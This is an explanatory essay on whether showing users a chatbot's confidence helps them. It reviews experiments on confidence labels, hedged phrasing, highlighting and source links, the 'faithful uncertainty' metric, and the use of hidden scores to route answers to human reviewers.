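In the formula for expected harm, $b$ is the chance that someone who sees an error believes it. Displaying a score could lower $b$ for wrong answers, provided it doesn't also make people disbelieve correct ones. Raman and colleagues doubted that showing users the model's confidence would be enough, and experiments on readers mostly support that doubt.

These experiments measure how far people trust a system, whether they accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones, and whether they check anything. A change in one doesn't guarantee a change in the others. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct, and a reader accepts all 100, making 80 right decisions. If a warning lowers the reader's trust and leads them to reject one answer in ten at random, they accept 72 correct answers and reject 2 wrong ones, so the number of right decisions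 falls to 74. If the reader instead looks up the ten answers with the lowest confidence and finds that five are wrong, the number rises to 85.

### Labels, percentages and sources

For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151, all in the United States. The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was but disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

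People interpret the same score differently, and so act on it differently. If an answer makes five claims and has a confidence score of 80%, one reader will think it is probably all true, another will look for the one false claim, and a third will do nothing. Most interviewees still preferred percentages to words such as "high", because numbers seemed more exact.

In the survey, 79% of people said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 59% for everyday information. About 95% said they checked some answers but not all. They mostly checked by searching online or reading the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was came up among the least common methods.

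For the experiment, each participant studied one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The answer was either correct or wrong, and the wrong starting dose was five times the correct one. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw one of these displays:

- a label giving high or low confidence
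- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- icons for sources, with confident or doubtful wording in the answer

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was correct and rated their trust again.

On a five-point scale, answers displayed with high confidence got an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and those displayed with low confidence got 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the display affected people's judgement about as much as actual correctness did, and both effects were small. The researchers assigned confidence levels independently of whether answers were correct, so the experiment doesn't directly show what an accurate score would do. But the two effects didn't interact significantly, and if they simply add,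 a display that was always right would widen the gap between ratings of correct and incorrect answers from 0.15 to about 0.30 points.

Simple labels produced the highest initial trust, followed by source icons. Both produced more trust than percentages, but by only 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations, and ratings often did not differ from those of people who saw no indicator. Higher trust is no advantage here, since it applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. People were more sceptical of medical answers whatever the display. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators also had less effect on medical questions, although they found no significant interaction between confidence level and topic.

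Once participants knew whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. An indicator adds little once the result is known, but it could still be useful outside an experiment, where people often have to act on an answer without learning whether it was right.

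Overall, trust fell more after high confidence than after low confidence, perhaps partly because it started higher. Interviewees found a correct answer with low confidence merely confusing, but one said of a wrong answer with high confidence, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." The paper suggests that cautious indicators may be preferable. However, deliberately lowering the numbers would worsen their calibration and lead people to check more correct answers.

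### When people have to decide

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct, based on its explanation. The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

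In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with different degrees of certainty, such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with the default explanations.

However, the participants' own answers to multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across both experiments with GPT-3.5, they got 51% right, about the same as the model's 52%. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people which answer is correct, and most of the participants had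 no expertise in the subjects. The models are old, but people would have the same problem with a newer model's doubtful answers.

People who can look things up might make better use of a warning. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four correct and four wrong. Participants could search the web and follow links before answering. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a red bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading behind individual words.

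None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers, while the shading made them agree with the model more often. People who saw scores for each step also searched less and opened fewer links, so the display partly replaced the checking it was meant to encourage.

This result applies to scores that developers can easily produce today, not to well-calibrated ones, because the researchers did not select answers for the quality of their confidence signals. They used stated confidence to score whole answers and steps, and token probabilities to score words, so the displays differed in signal and appearance as well as level of detail. With about 48 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small gain in accuracy.

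*PaperTrail* (2026) found a similar gap between trust and behaviour. Its interface matches claims in answers about research papers with the supporting evidence. In a test with 26 people, the interface lowered trust in the model by 0.44 standard deviations but did not significantly change how much participants relied on the model.

### Wording, highlighting and links

Hedged wording can change people's decisions, but the effect depends on the phrase. Villavicencio and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and others in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." conveys much the same doubt but was less effective.

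*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how many people would rely on an answer introduced by various phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that about 25 people judged each phrase. If so, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be only four people, but the difference between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to be due to chance. A developer who wants to express a confidence of 0.6 in words has to test the phrase on readers, because "I'm not sure" would lead nearly all of them to dismiss an answer that is more likely right than wrong.

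Highlighting has had mixed results. According to Warren and colleagues, one study found that highlighting phrases by how factual they were made answers easier to validate and increased trust. Another found that highlighting uncertain passages reduced reliance on wrong answers but also led people to reject more correct ones. The shading in the medical experiment increased agreement with the model, perhaps because marking a few words as doubtful makes the rest look safe. Unlike a percentage for the whole answer, highlighting at least shows readers where to start checking.

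Readers can use links to check a claim, but only if they open them. Warren and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Kim and others, sources made people more confident in their answers. People who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on the system, though they still sometimes relied on it too much. Several interviewees said that checking took effort, and some had followed links to pages that didn't exist. They preferred a short excerpt that opened beneath the claim, which takes less effort than finding the passage on another website.

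### Faithful uncertainty

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a model's wording should match its internal confidence, a property they call faithful uncertainty. They measure the internal confidence in an assertion $A$ by sampling $k$ more answers and counting the number $m$ that contradict it:

$$\mathrm{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{m}{k}$$

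The decisiveness of the wording, $\mathrm{dec}(A)$, is the probability that a reader would give the assertion based only on how the response expresses it. In practice a language model estimates this. For a response $R$ that makes the assertions $A(R)$, faithfulness is one minus the average gap:

$$\mathrm{faithfulness}(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{|A(R)|}\sum_{A \in A(R)}\big|\,\mathrm{dec}(A) - \mathrm{conf}(A)\,\big|$$

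Suppose a model writes that a bridge opened in 1932, and four of ten further samples give another year. The model's internal confidence is then 0.6. If the sentence "It opened in 1932" has a decisiveness of 0.95, its faithfulness is 0.65. If the model instead writes "I think it opened in 1932, but I could be wrong", with a decisiveness of 0.65, the faithfulness rises to 0.95.

A model that never hedges can get a high average faithfulness score if it is nearly always confident. The researchers therefore use a version called cMFG, which gives every level of confidence equal weight. A model that never hedges scores 0.5 on cMFG. Its decisiveness is always 1, so its faithfulness equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 over levels from 0 to 1. Any model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence also scores 0.5. Yona and colleagues report scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models.

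Prompting helps models express their uncertainty faithfully, but not enough. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), which introduced the cMFG measure, found that models scored close to 0.5 without special instructions. When told to express uncertainty, GPT-4 scored at best 0.63 and Gemini Ultra 0.7. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that such prompts raised cMFG by up to 0.2, although models still hedged when they were confident and sounded sure when they were not. Models can also be trained to express uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that two models with 8 billion parameters learned to do so in more varied and natural language than models trained with an earlier method.

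The case for hedging is that withholding uncertain answers also removes many correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71 for a model that gets 25% of questions wrong. To reduce wrong answers to 5% of all questions, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers, and about one in eight of the remaining answers was still wrong. With an AUROC of 0.85, it lost about 28% of its correct answers. If the model hedges instead, readers still see those answers and can decide how to use them.

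A faithful answer can still be false. A model that firmly states the Great Wall myth in every sample gets a perfect score. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. They also redefine hallucination as a confident error, so a false statement with a suitable hedge no longer counts. Under that definition, a company could lower its model's hallucination rate without reducing the number of false statements, and the benefit to readers would depend entirely on how they interpreted the hedges.

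Faithful wording can also conflict with calibration. If a model gives the same answer in 90% of samples but such answers are right only 70% of the time, faithful wording conveys 90%, while under the Berkeley proposal it would convey 70%. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine needs the 70% figure. Yona and colleagues intend "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, but Warren and colleagues report no interviewee who understood confidence that way.

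One objection is that users prefer decisive answers and will find constant hedging tiresome. The paper responds that a model can hedge only the doubtful part, such as one date or one line of code. It also recommends wording that shows why the model is unsure. "It depends on what you mean" invites the user to clarify the question, whereas "I don't recall" gives the user a reason to look elsewhere. A single percentage would not distinguish between the two.

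### What chatbots show in 2026

Villavicencio and colleagues report that warnings that the system can make mistakes are everywhere on the major chat platforms, and Warren and colleagues report that source links are common in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Neither paper mentions a major chatbot that attaches a calibrated probability to every answer. A general warning, like a score that never changes, can't help a reader choose which answers to check.

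More specific warnings can lower trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared a generic disclaimer with four ways of explaining the risks of using chatbots for health information. People who saw the explanations were generally less comfortable relying on a chatbot instead of a traditional search, and the decline was largest and most consistent for medical questions. These results are based on how comfortable people said they would be, and do not show that anyone got better at spotting wrong answers.

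Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has studied how chatbot errors appear to ordinary users. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark, staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked responses to 22 questions by hand for factual accuracy, openness about uncertainty and sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions.

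Readers would often have no reason to suspect the mistakes. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current. Others described a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A score based on agreement could miss both kinds of mistake, but it would more easily catch answers that changed from one day to the next. The benchmark has only 22 questions, so it is better for identifying kinds of error than for estimating how common they are.

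Full Fact has also reported that Grok, xAI's chatbot, made errors about breaking news. It identified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv, and said a police video of a recent London rally came from a protest in 2020. People who ask a chatbot whether a video is real are already doing the checking that warnings are meant to encourage, but a confident wrong answer can still mislead them.

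### Scores that users never see

A system can act on a score without showing it to the user. If the score crosses a threshold, the system can send the output to a reviewer, withhold it, or search for more evidence. The threshold is based on how serious an error would be. Software applies it the same way every time, and users don't have to interpret a percentage.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a reviewer has time to read 200. A random selection would contain about 20 of the wrong answers. If the score has an AUROC of 0.8, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the 200 answers scored as most uncertain would contain nearly 60. That is a large improvement over random selection, even though the same score would be of little use to someone reading a single answer. More than 40 wrong answers would still reach users, with nothing to distinguish them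 from the correct ones.

The reviewer also has to be able to recognise errors. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants did worse than the model when they overruled it, so a reviewer without expertise or a reliable source might reject correct answers and approve wrong ones. Reviewers should read a random sample of the answers whose scores mark them as safe. Otherwise the company won't know how many confident errors it is missing, and its graded set will end up containing only doubtful cases.

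Yona and colleagues propose that an AI system should search for information when its internal uncertainty is high, which they argue works better than fixed rules about types of question. Searching for everything wastes time, but a system that searches too rarely relies on whatever it retained from training. However, a model can have high confidence in a fact that has changed since its training, so the system still needs a rule to look up facts that go out of date.
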